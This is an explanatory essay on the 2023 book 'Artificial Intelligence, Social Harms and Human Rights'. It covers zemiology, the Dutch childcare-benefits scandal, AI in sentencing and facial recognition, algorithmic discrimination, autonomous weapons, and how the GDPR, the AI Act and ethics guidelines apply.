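# "Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights" (2023), edited by Aleš Završnik and Katja Simončič

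## What is the book, and what does it mean by social harm?

*Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* is a collection of ten chapters on the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what law and ethics can do to prevent it. Aleš Završnik and Katja Simončič edited the book, and Palgrave Macmillan published it in January 2023 in a series on critical criminology, a branch of criminology that questions the state's definition of crime. Završnik is a senior researcher at the Institute of Criminology and a full professor at the Faculty of Law, both in Ljubljana. Simončič studies social harm and white-collar crime, and worked at the Slovenian labour ministry when the book appeared.

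The Slovenian Research Agency funded part of the research through a project on human rights and trustworthy AI, which Završnik led from 2019 to 2021. A conference in Ljubljana on 15 June 2021, "Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights and Social Harm", contributed to the book's arguments and clearly to its title. The editors finished the text in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the book's statements about what AI can do describe an earlier generation of systems.

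The book's ten chapters, arranged in four parts, cover criminal sentencing, police facial recognition, autonomous weapons, discrimination by private companies, research ethics, European guidelines, algorithms for moral decisions, corporate duties, space law and the ownership of technology companies. The publisher's description names border control first among its examples, but none of the chapters is about borders. An online bookseller still lists sixteen chapters, apparently from an earlier plan, including one on ETIAS, the European Union's system for screening visa-exempt travellers before they arrive. Eight of the sixteen appear in the published book, some under new titles. Those left out include an opening overview by the two editors, where a reader would have looked for a definition of social harm.

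### Human-rights law and zemiology

Human-rights law consists of binding rules, in treaties and constitutions, that protect individuals mainly against states. Under the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), for example, a person who has exhausted their options in national courts can bring a complaint against the government to a court in Strasbourg. There must be a victim, a right listed in the treaty and a state responsible for the breach. In her chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights*, Lottie Lane, a legal scholar at Groningen, traces this emphasis on states to the years after the Second World War, when the framework developed in response to the danger from governments rather than businesses.

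Zemiology is the study of social harm, which means damage to people, society or the environment, whether or not any law forbids it. The name comes from a Greek word for harm. The field grew out of criminologists' dissatisfaction with legal definitions of crime. The Open University's *Social harm* traces its theory to Edwin Sutherland's 1945 article on whether white-collar crime is crime. Presser dates the field's formal launch to a 1999 meeting of social scientists in Bristol. A founding collection, *Beyond Criminology*, followed in 2004. Its editors later conceded, in an article for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, that the word "zemiology" had received a mixed reception.

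Several of the founding essays reappear in Dorling, Gordon and colleagues (2008), *Criminal obsessions*. In the first, Paddy Hillyard and Steve Tombs argue that no act is intrinsically a crime. Acts become crimes through the law and the institutions that apply it, and whether an act is treated as a crime is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The police in England and Wales record more than 1,000 kinds of offence, most of which do little physical or financial harm. Britain had over a million workplace injuries a year but only about 1,000 successfully prosecuted health and safety offences.

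Part of the trouble, they argue, is that criminal law focuses on intention. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, in which a mine executive who cuts corners on safety wishes nobody in particular any harm but knows that somebody will probably get hurt. A murderer usually has one victim in mind, while the executive is indifferent to the safety of a whole workforce, yet the law treats the executive's conduct as a regulatory matter. The example applies easily to software, since the people who build a faulty scoring system rarely wish anyone ill.

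Hillyard and Tombs propose studying physical, financial, emotional and sexual harm instead, and perhaps also damage to people's autonomy and their access to culture and information. Not all critical criminologists followed them, and *From crime to social harm?* (Hillyard and Tombs, 2007) describes a continuing dispute over whether to keep or abandon the concept of crime.

The standard objection to "harm" is that it is too vague to organise a discipline, whereas "crime" refers to a written standard. The worry predates zemiology. Lasslett (2010), in *Crime or social harm*, recalls that the criminologist Paul Tappan criticised scholars for impoverishing the category of crime, and that research on the crimes of the powerful has faced this criticism ever since. Dorling and colleagues reply that harm is the firmer concept. Countries agree on what counts as a death, a serious injury, a disease or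 a financial loss, and the World Health Organization and similar bodies compile comparable figures. Crime has no such common measure. As examples of the most frequent offences, they cite not paying the television licence in Britain and being rude to a public official in Turkey. They admit that defining harm is partly a moral choice, but say the same is true of defining crime, and that zemiologists at least make the choice openly, so others can contest it.

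This reply works well for injuries and debts, but less well for lost autonomy or a damaged democracy, which people often attribute to AI and for which no agency keeps agreed figures. Simon Pemberton, a later zemiologist, tried to define the concept more precisely. According to the summary by Tombs (2016) in *Social Harm*, Pemberton defines a harm as an event or instance that demonstrably compromises "human flourishing", and it may affect health, autonomy or relationships. It is social if it was preventable, either because someone could have foreseen it or because society could have altered the conditions behind it. Tombs nevertheless calls the approach a work in progress, with its definition still unsettled. Raymen (2019), in *The Enigma of Social Harm and the Barrier of Liberalism*, sees a risk that the concept will become too vague to use, and argues that zemiology needs a theory of the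 good.

### The preface's scheme and the four areas

In his preface to the collection, Završnik sorts the effects of AI by scale. At the micro level, systems that help decide an individual's rights and obligations may interfere with privacy, data protection, equality, autonomy and dignity. At the meso and macro levels, AI affects how democracy functions, worsens social and economic inequality across the world and increases social sorting, the division of a population into categories that receive different treatment. Završnik does not say where meso ends and macro begins. Human-rights law closely fits the micro level and social harm the other two, though he does not assign them this way. An individual can take most of the micro-level interferences to court in some form, but the wider effects have no obvious claimant.

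The scheme rests on the premise that AI tools are products of a particular society, economy and culture, and that they then help to reshape that society, for worse or for better. One of the preface's examples is predictive policing. The software learns from police records, which partly reflect where officers have already patrolled, so it sends them back to the same neighbourhoods, where they generate more records. Minority communities end up with disproportionate policing, which could do damage even if every patrol were lawful.

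On pages 104 to 106, in a chapter on computer vision, Završnik names four areas in which AI has had its gravest consequences:

- Automated decision-making in public administration, meaning software that makes or prepares decisions about people's rights, duties or opportunities. The examples include racially biased probation algorithms in the United States and the British algorithm of 2020 that adjusted exam grades to prevent inflation. Company software for screening job applicants appears here too, although companies are not public administration.
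- Computer vision, the automated analysis of images. The techniques that detect skin cancer also support facial recognition, which has produced discriminatory results, and software that claims to read emotions.
- Language models, which learn from text scraped from the internet, with its personal data, prejudice and falsehood. Završnik's examples are GPT-3, LaMDA and BLOOM, all from before ChatGPT, and the discussion extends to image generators and deepfakes.
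- Targeted advertising and recommendation systems. Because platforms often put engagement first, these systems can spread offensive material, confirm what users already believe and help outsiders to meddle in elections.

For contrast, the chapter mentions AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which poses no problem for "the legal position of individuals". This legal test of seriousness suits the first area best and the last one badly, because much of what Završnik fears from recommendation systems is a decline in the quality of democracy, which can happen without changing anyone's legal position.

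### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Automated fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits, a case from the first area, illustrates the difference between the two vocabularies. It led the Dutch government to resign in 2021, and Završnik mentions it briefly on page 105, citing Amnesty International. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small paperwork errors, and had demanded that they repay their entire benefits. A risk model helped select applications for scrutiny, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

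The clearest rights breaches concern discrimination and personal data. In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality. Lawyers can also invoke at least two rights under the ECHR. The Convention protects possessions, which include benefits to which a person is legally entitled. It also protects the right to a fair hearing, which parents were unlikely to get when they could not find out what they had done wrong.

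A zemiologist would start with the households. Parents fell into debt, and some lost jobs or homes. Relationships broke down under the strain, and children grew up with the consequences. Pemberton's three categories of health, autonomy and relationships describe these harms better than any single right does, partly because much of the damage reached people about whom the tax authority had made no decision. The loss of trust in the state is even harder for a court to compensate.

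The Dutch government first promised each wronged parent 30,000 euros, then passed legislation in 2022 that added support for children and former partners. In effect, that legislation recognised some of the harm that an inquiry limited to the original decisions would have missed. The compensation scheme was still working through claims in 2025.

How much of this harm the software caused is open to question. The model picked out files, but officials pursued the families, and until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted a harsh reading of the law under which a family could lose the whole benefit over a small error. The model therefore entered a system that was already punitive, which supports the preface's premise. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, by Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, applies zemiology to three well-documented algorithmic failures. It suggests that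 algorithms may change how harms emerge, how far they extend and on whom they fall more than they change what harms arise. This case fits that argument, because demands for repayment are an old kind of harm, and the nationality indicator helped to steer them towards migrant families.

### How far the book develops the concept, and how reviewers read it

The collection offers little analysis of this kind. Its index lists "social harm" on nine of 276 pages and has no entry for zemiology. All nine pages are in chapters 5, 9 and 10, so the index lists none in the chapters on sentencing, facial recognition, weapons and discrimination, where the concept would have been useful. On page 102, Završnik credits zemiology with showing that the law often misses indirect and long-term damage, but he names none of its founders and moves on to the relation between law and ethics.

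Five of the nine indexed pages belong to chapter 9, on space law, by Iva Ramuš Cvetkovič and Marko Drobnjak. On page 209 they restrict their subject to material damage from environmental change and set aside violations of privacy and other human rights. They then link environmental damage to social harm because it affects the quality of human lives. The link is reasonable, and none of the other indexed pages comes closer to a definition, but their use of the term later changes. On page 218 they claim that "do no harm" in most ethical guidelines for developers refers to social harm, and on page 220 they use the term for harm that one state's activities in space could cause another.

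Chapter 10, by Simončič and Tonja Jerele, is closer to the zemiological tradition. On pages 246 to 249 it lists harms including lost jobs, rising inequality, the manipulation of voters and the energy that data centres consume, and connects them to the ownership of AI companies. But even this chapter doesn't define social harm, though it does define social good. The book uses the concept mostly to remind readers that legality is not enough, and doesn't develop it into a method for deciding which harms are worst or who bears them.

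The reviewers did not complain about this. Cvar (2022), whose review appeared in a Slovenian journal issue dated the year before the book, describes law and ethics as the book's guiding thread and admires its mixture of social science, humanities and computing. Cvar considers the criticism of the idea that technology is neutral the most important point in Završnik's chapter. Gotsis (2024), a professor at the University of Athens, calls the volume important and repeats the publisher's statement about border control.

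Gotsis does find the picture "more complicated" in places. Gotsis argues that most corporations are still strategically unprepared to answer public concerns about AI, which is a problem for the book because it asks a good deal of them. AI can also make a job more meaningful by building skills, or less meaningful by shrinking the human part of it, reducing contact with colleagues and limiting autonomy. A worker whose job becomes less meaningful in this way may have no legal claim against anyone. This is a social harm in the founders' sense, but neither reviewer mentions zemiology.

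## What happens to rights when AI sentences, identifies, selects or targets people?

The book's first four chapters focus on the law. They cover the rights that AI puts at risk in criminal courts, police work, business and war, with one chapter on each. Since the editors finished the text in 2022, the European Union has passed the AI Act, a general law on AI that deals with many of the same issues but excludes weapons.

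### Sentencing

German law gives judges wide discretion in sentencing, and researchers have found considerable regional differences between sentences in comparable cases. In chapter 1, Kaspar, Harrendorf and colleagues (2023) ask whether AI could narrow these differences and whether the ECHR would allow it. A system trained on past judgments could show a judge what sentences colleagues have imposed in similar cases. In principle, it could also pass the sentence itself, as a "robot judge". American courts already use software in sentencing, mostly to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The best-known program, COMPAS, is a statistical formula that doesn't learn. Sentencing guidelines or a plain database of earlier sentences might also make sentences more consistent, without AI.

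Article 3 of the ECHR forbids inhuman or degrading treatment, without exception. Kaspar and colleagues think that an opaque system, whose reasoning even experts cannot follow, might breach it by turning the defendant into an object of data processing. Their evidence is thin. The Strasbourg court has never decided a case of this kind, and although participants in one study called the assessment of job applicants by algorithm alone "humiliating", Article 3 applies only to severe treatment. The objection is strongest against a robot judge, because even if the output is explained, a machine has still decided the case.

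Article 6, the right to a fair trial, poses a greater problem. It guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and the Strasbourg court expects a tribunal's members to have technical competence and moral integrity. Kaspar and colleagues take this to mean that software must have an error rate no higher than a qualified judge's, reason about the law as well as one, and contain no irrelevant factors or hidden overrides in its code. They think no system met that standard in 2022, but a later one might. A justice ministry could pay for a robot judge, as it pays human judges, but could not influence its design or alter its results.

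Most of these objections to replacing judges don't apply to a support tool, provided judges are free to ignore it and face no disciplinary consequences when they do. But unlike a robot judge, a support tool is vulnerable to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion as if it were binding. Kaspar and colleagues cite research which found that this bias grows as suggestions become harder to check, and that warning people about it is not enough. Giving them more time and fewer tasks at once may help, but that weakens one of the main arguments for the software, that it would save overworked courts time.

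In both versions, it matters whether the defence can contest the output. Defendants may challenge the witnesses against them, and the Strasbourg court extends this right to experts and computer files. A program that predicts reoffending serves the same purpose as an expert witness, so the defence should be able to challenge it too. Kaspar and colleagues borrow the court's test for absent witnesses, which considers whether there was a good reason for the absence, whether the evidence was decisive, and whether other safeguards compensated for the absence. Under this test, a court would need a good reason to use an opaque risk score and could not normally treat it as decisive. The defendant would need to know which variables the program uses and how it weighs them. A judge who relies on an opaque suggestion also cannot give proper reasons for the sentence. Explainable software would help, although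 few defendants could afford an expert to examine it.

The remaining articles also apply to both versions:

- Article 7 allows no punishment without law. A new system would give some offenders harsher sentences than they would have received before, so legislation must authorise it and name the main factors it considers.
- Article 8 protects private life, including personal data. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting tax and benefit fraud, breached this article, partly because the public could not find out how it worked.
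- Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights. Software can learn it from past sentences, or from factors closely linked to a minority, and opacity makes it hard to detect. Researchers still dispute whether COMPAS overrates the risk posed by Black offenders.

Kaspar and colleagues conclude that the ECHR limits how a state may design such systems but does not prohibit them. They would still like legislators to ask first whether courts need the systems.

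The effect of AI sentencing on rights depends partly on whether more uniform sentences are better, and Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that they necessarily are. Many philosophers of punishment object to disparity because they think offenders should get what they deserve, but many of them also think current sentences are far too harsh. Suppose two burglars each deserve one year in prison, and one judge would give two years and another six. If a tool trained on these judges' decisions gives both burglars four years, they still serve six undeserved years in total, and the one who would have received two years is worse off.

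One objection to this conclusion is that equal treatment has value in itself, but Ryberg replies that nobody has worked out how to weigh it against giving people the right sentence. Another is that consistency strengthens trust in the courts, but that is an empirical question, and the public may never notice disparity that follows no pattern. A third is that each additional undeserved year is worse than the one before. If the wrong grew with the square of the excess, the total in the example would fall from 26 to 18, and the tool would have done some good. Ryberg mentions a view of this kind in a footnote and finds it hard to justify, though many people would probably accept it.

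Training the tool on ideal sentences would avoid the problem, but someone would first have to work out those sentences for a large number of cases, and courts could hardly use the results if they differed greatly from existing law. The standard that Kaspar and colleagues set for a robot judge faces the same difficulty, because measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct sentence, and there is no agreement on what that is.

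The AI Act now regulates these tools, banning some uses and attaching conditions to others that it classes as high-risk, including systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and design for human oversight, and the act explicitly mentions automation bias. Its preamble reserves the final decision in court for humans. Since February 2025 the act has also banned predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

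The high-risk rules were due to apply to uses such as sentencing in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The bodies responsible for them missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought time. The delay still matters to defendants, because a court can adopt a tool in the meantime without these safeguards.

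### Facial recognition

Facial recognition can be used on anyone whose face a camera captures, from a distance and without consent, whereas fingerprints and DNA usually come from people the police already suspect. Its results are never certain, as Patricia Faraldo Cabana, a legal scholar at A Coruña, explains in chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* (pages 39 to 42). Two photographs of the same face never coincide exactly, because light, pose, age and the camera all change the image. The software therefore reduces each face to a template, calculates how similar two templates are, and counts any score above a chosen threshold as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, and a higher one misses more of the people the police are looking for.

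Even a low error rate can produce several false matches in a large database. To take invented numbers, suppose the police compare a picture of a robber with a million photographs, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search will produce about ten false matches. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, and without other evidence each has roughly a 9% chance of being the robber. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. A stricter threshold, with one false match per million comparisons, would cut the number to about one, but it would also make the software more likely to miss the robber.

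The threshold therefore affects the presumption of innocence, and the software's designers can set it as they like. Faraldo Cabana argues that it should reflect the aims of criminal justice, and cites William Blackstone's principle that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

The chapter found no regulated training for the human reviewers who are meant to catch errors, and no common standard of accuracy. It cites many studies in which police officers, judges and jurors gave biometric evidence too much weight. Women and minorities may also face more of the errors, since software trained on police photographs is more likely to misidentify them. For a fair trial, the defence would need to know the system's error rates and which other matches the police disregarded, but manufacturers often keep the workings of their products secret.

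Collecting and storing images both raise privacy problems. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. States already hold photographs of most adults for driving licences and identity cards, and Faraldo Cabana calls using them for new purposes "function creep". Police in some EU countries may search civil databases like these, which include people who are not suspected of anything. Faraldo Cabana still favours facial recognition and wants to make it more useful to investigators. She calls for clearer national laws and minimum accuracy standards under which police could use it in exceptional cases.

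A footnote on page 45 wrongly cites the 2019 High Court judgment in *Bridges* as finding that the South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The High Court ruled for the police, but the Court of Appeal found the use unlawful in 2020. It objected to gaps in the rules and safeguards, and the police resumed using the technology after revising them. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). It held that Moscow police violated a peaceful lone protester's rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition to identify him and then to find and arrest him on the metro.

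By 2021, two years before the book appeared, eleven EU countries had introduced facial recognition in criminal investigations, and seven more expected to do so by 2022. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from using it live in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if national law allows it and, except in urgent cases, a judge or an independent authority approves in advance. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage.

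Searching recorded footage afterwards, as in the robber example, remains legal. The act treats it as high-risk, so the main safeguards do not apply until December 2027. The bans that the Digital Omnibus added took effect on 2 December 2026, but they cover intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes.

### Employment, goods and services

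Karmen Lutman's chapter in *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* examines horizontal legal relationships, which are between private parties, such as employer and applicant, rather than with the state. Private law starts from freedom of contract, so people may generally choose whom they deal with, whatever their reasons. Employment is the traditional exception because an employer's power over staff resembles a state's power over its citizens.

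EU law reflects this difference. In employment, its directives forbid discrimination based on sex, race or ethnicity, age, disability, sexual orientation, and religion or belief. In access to goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant for being 60 therefore needs a justification the law accepts, while a shop can charge a 60-year-old more without breaching these directives. National law can go further. Slovenia's act covers both fields and also forbids discrimination based on education, financial status or any other personal circumstance.

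Most discrimination by software is indirect, which means that a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A system with no data on applicants' ethnicity may still mark down a postcode closely linked to it. Biased training data can have a similar effect. Amazon trained an experimental hiring program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the program learned to prefer male candidates. Automated video interviews have given lower ratings to people of colour, autistic people and candidates with non-native accents. An employer cannot defend such results by pointing to customers' prejudices. Lutman argues that employers should not escape liability on the grounds that the software is self-learning either, since it has no legal capacity and they chose to use it.

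Discrimination in targeted job advertising is harder to challenge, even though employment law applies to job advertisements. Lutman gives the example of a Verizon advertisement on Facebook, aimed at people aged 25 to 36 who lived in Washington or had recently visited it, and who had shown an interest in finance. Under EU law, such an age limit would need an objective justification. But a 50-year-old who never saw the advertisement would not receive a rejection letter and would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

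The law on consumer advertising has gaps. The directive on sex equality in goods and services excludes the content of advertising, so it is doubtful whether it governs who sees an offer. The goods and services rules do not cover age or religion. Since the book appeared, the EU's Digital Services Act has closed part of the gap by forbidding online platforms to target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and income do not count as sensitive data. A company that shows its best loan offers only to people in rich districts may break no discrimination law, although it could do a good deal of social harm over time.

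Victims who do suspect discrimination struggle to prove it. Under the directives, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none. But a rejected applicant rarely has such facts. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. Lutman reports a proposal that courts should presume an opaque system used a forbidden ground when its result is discriminatory and nobody can explain it.

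Audits could supply the missing facts by comparing groups. If a program invited 200 of 1,000 male applicants to interview and 120 of 1,000 equally qualified women, an auditor could see the gap, though no rejected woman could detect it from her own case. The auditor could also submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, or check which groups received an advertisement. Audits require access to the system and often to sensitive data about applicants. A gap between groups doesn't settle the legal question, because the employer may still be able to justify it.

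From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover recruitment software (including targeted job advertisements), credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. They will require testing for bias in systems that applicants cannot examine. They will not cover ordinary retail prices or most consumer advertising.

In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have extended protection against discrimination in goods and services to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Lutman regards the failure to adopt it as a missed opportunity. Adoption requires every member state to agree, and in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight.

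### Autonomous weapons

In chapter 3, Kristian Humble, a law lecturer at Greenwich, argues for a binding treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Humble doubts that anyone can program the second judgment in advance, because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because no court can punish a machine, and a programmer or commander may not have been able to foresee what it did. Humble would therefore ban weapons that lack "meaningful human control".

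The chapter often weakens this case by mixing autonomous weapons with drones. Most of its figures on drone strikes and sales concern aircraft that humans pilot remotely, and the existing rules on command responsibility still work for those pilots. The chapter is more convincing on the weakness of soft law, meaning guidelines that aren't legally binding. A 2016 declaration on armed drones called for "responsible" use without defining it, and the eleven principles on autonomous weapons that governments adopted in 2019 largely repeat existing law.

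Humble hoped the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would agree to negotiate a treaty, and wanted another forum if they did not. The parties have still not agreed to do so. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open.

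Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could now pursue it elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and if they also stayed out of this one, it would not bind some of the states most able to build autonomous weapons. The AI Act does not cover these weapons, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

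## Where does existing law fall short, and what can ethics add?

In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* (page viii), Završnik recommends existing law, including human-rights law, as a way to prevent harm, because industry self-regulation is difficult to enforce. But in chapter 5 he argues that the law is incomplete and that ethics should supplement it through ex-ante assessment, a review of a system's likely harms before anyone builds or uses it.

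### The case against law alone

Završnik first argues (p. 102) that the law often fails to cover indirect and long-term harms, as zemiologists have shown. His later example is "dark patterns", design tricks that keep people using an app or steer them into choices they would not otherwise make. Consumer law could in principle deal with these, but nobody has settled where persuasion becomes manipulation. Someone who gradually loses hours a day to an app may be unable to point to a moment when the company broke a rule.

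Existing law also falls short where its standards are open-ended. The GDPR requires "fair" processing of personal data, which roughly means that processing should not go beyond what people reasonably expect or harm them without justification. Engineers can't turn that standard into a specification, even though a court can apply it to a particular dispute. Similarly, the ban on indirect discrimination does not specify how large a gap between two groups is acceptable.

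Powerful companies can also use the law to their advantage, for example by hiring more lawyers than a regulator can afford. Enforcing rights under the GDPR has become a huge task for individuals and campaigners, including the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. This is a good argument for better-funded regulators but a weak one for ethics, because a company that can outspend a regulator can ignore an ethics code without penalty.

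### The case against ethics alone

Companies, governments and international bodies published many ethical guidelines for AI in the late 2010s. Jobin and colleagues, whose 2019 survey Završnik cites, compared 84 of them and found five common principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. Few specified which school of ethics they followed, although a utilitarian, who judges an action by its effect on overall welfare, may accept something a follower of Kant would forbid.

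The guidelines also lacked enforcement. There was usually no independent body to hear complaints, and no agreed qualification for AI ethicists. Critics accused companies of "ethics washing" (making a practice look more ethical than it is) and "ethics shopping" (choosing whichever principles require the least change).

Two of these critics thought industry was doing this deliberately. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote in 2019 that industry mentioned human rights in its codes to gain legitimacy but left out the substance of human-rights law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, complained the same year that industry organised ethical debates to delay regulation. The EU passed the AI Act five years later, though the debates may have slowed it down.

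Završnik accepts much of this criticism but still thinks ethics has been useful. Ethical arguments were among the first to draw attention to the risks of AI, and company codes at least involved the engineers who would have to fix the problems. Ethicists and policymakers also developed tools such as the algorithmic impact assessment, which Canada requires for some government systems.

### A binding treaty on AI

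One remedy for unenforceable principles is to put them in a treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. It requires states to ensure that AI complies with principles including dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

The treaty is not yet in force. Wahl writes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three member states still have to ratify.

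Even once in force, the treaty would leave states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. They can apply its principles to companies, as Norway and the EU have declared they will, or address the risks by other measures, as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU intends to apply the principles through the AI Act, so the treaty may add little to what companies in the EU already have to do. The treaty also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. Its principles are about as general as those in the ethics guidelines, so a laboratory would still have to work out what they require.

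### A laboratory collects photographs of faces

Završnik's main example comes from computer vision. A laboratory might download 100,000 photographs of faces from public social-media profiles to train an image-recognition system. He sets out three defences that computer scientists offer for this kind of collection (pp. 123–124).

Consent under the GDPR has to be informed and specific, so someone who posts a holiday picture online hasn't agreed to its use in training a vision system. This counts against the first argument, that people implicitly agreed to the use of their photographs by putting them online. The person in the picture also may not be the one who posted it.

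The second defence is that the laboratory wants to learn relationships between pixels, not who the people are, and that nobody could reconstruct a face from the trained model. But the GDPR protects data about anyone who is identifiable, whatever the laboratory's motives, and it applies as soon as the laboratory downloads and stores a picture. In 2023 researchers also recovered recognisable photographs of real people from image generators trained on those photographs, which weakens the claim that faces cannot be reconstructed.

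The third defence is that scientists are no more responsible for misuse of a model than a knife-maker is for a murder. That may be fair for some later uses, but it doesn't justify how the laboratory obtained the photographs.

The laboratory therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. The chapter says there are seven, but its own footnote correctly lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. Završnik thinks only consent and legitimate interests suit research of this kind. Asking 100,000 strangers for consent is hardly practical. To rely on legitimate interests, the laboratory must show that it needs the photographs and that the interests of the people in them do not outweigh its own. (A public university performing its official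 tasks can't use this basis, and would normally rely on the public interest instead.)

Article 89 requires safeguards for scientific research, such as collecting no more data than necessary, and allows national laws to relax some individual rights, including the right to see one's data. It is not itself a legal basis for processing data. Under a related rule, researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose.

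To benefit from this treatment, the laboratory must be doing genuine research, which the GDPR does not precisely define. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, proposed three tests:

- The project processes personal data.
- It follows the ethical and methodological standards of its field, including informed consent, clear responsibility and independent supervision.
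- It aims to increase society's knowledge and welfare, and does not mainly serve private interests.

The laboratory clearly passes the first test. The second test brings ethics into the law, because the laboratory can't claim the legal privilege without meeting ethical standards. The third would probably exclude a company that was only improving its own product, but might allow a university project with some commercial funding.

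An ethics committee could ask questions on which the GDPR is vague, such as whether an image collection includes children and who chose the labels. In ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images central to the development of computer vision, a young man with a beer was labelled an "alcoholic" and a smiling girl in a swimsuit "promiscuous". A lawyer might argue that such labels are unfair or inaccurate under the GDPR, but a committee could simply tell a laboratory to remove them.

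The example leaves two problems unresolved. The second test mentions informed consent, which the laboratory was trying to avoid by relying on legitimate interests. If the standards of its field require consent for photographs from the web, the laboratory would still need to obtain it. The chapter also omits Article 9, which sets stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people. Those rules could stop the laboratory from building a facial recognition system even if it met all the other requirements.

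### Is the argument circular?

Van Dijk and colleagues, whom Završnik cites, object that AI ethics derives all its authority from human-rights law. If the law then refers back to ethics, each seems to rest on the other. Završnik concedes that this can be a problem (p. 130), but he follows the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor, who holds that ethical arguments may influence how lawyers interpret a rule, provided the interpretation stays connected to legal sources and accepted methods.

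This reply works if the ethical standards contain more than an instruction to obey the law. Medical researchers developed rules on informed consent and independent review decades before the GDPR, so a law that refers to those rules adds substance to its own requirements.

According to the chapter, computer vision had few such standards. One of the field's leading conferences, with about 10,000 participants, did not encourage authors to discuss possible harm to society until 2022. In a 2020 survey by the software company Anaconda, only 15% of data professionals said their team was actively addressing bias. Legal references to a field's ethical standards are therefore least useful where the field has neglected ethics.

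In chapter 6, Mariavittoria Catanzariti, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, makes a related criticism of the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines base their four principles and seven requirements on fundamental rights that EU law already protects. Catanzariti objects that legal rights express moral claims, so they can't also be the foundation for those claims. In practice, the guidelines let a company certify its own good behaviour by working through a checklist.

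Catanzariti is more concerned about the inferences that algorithms draw about people. To take an invented case, a shop's software might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The inference could be wrong even if every purchase was recorded correctly, or it could be right and reveal something she had told nobody. Catanzariti argues that neither building legal rules into software nor restating fundamental rights as ethical principles deals with this problem. The chapter identifies an important gap but doesn't propose a rule to fill it. Catanzariti also underestimates the value of restating rights, since a checklist can give an engineer more practical help than the right on which it is based.

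### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would directly affect the laboratory. They are part of the same package as the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but are still under negotiation.

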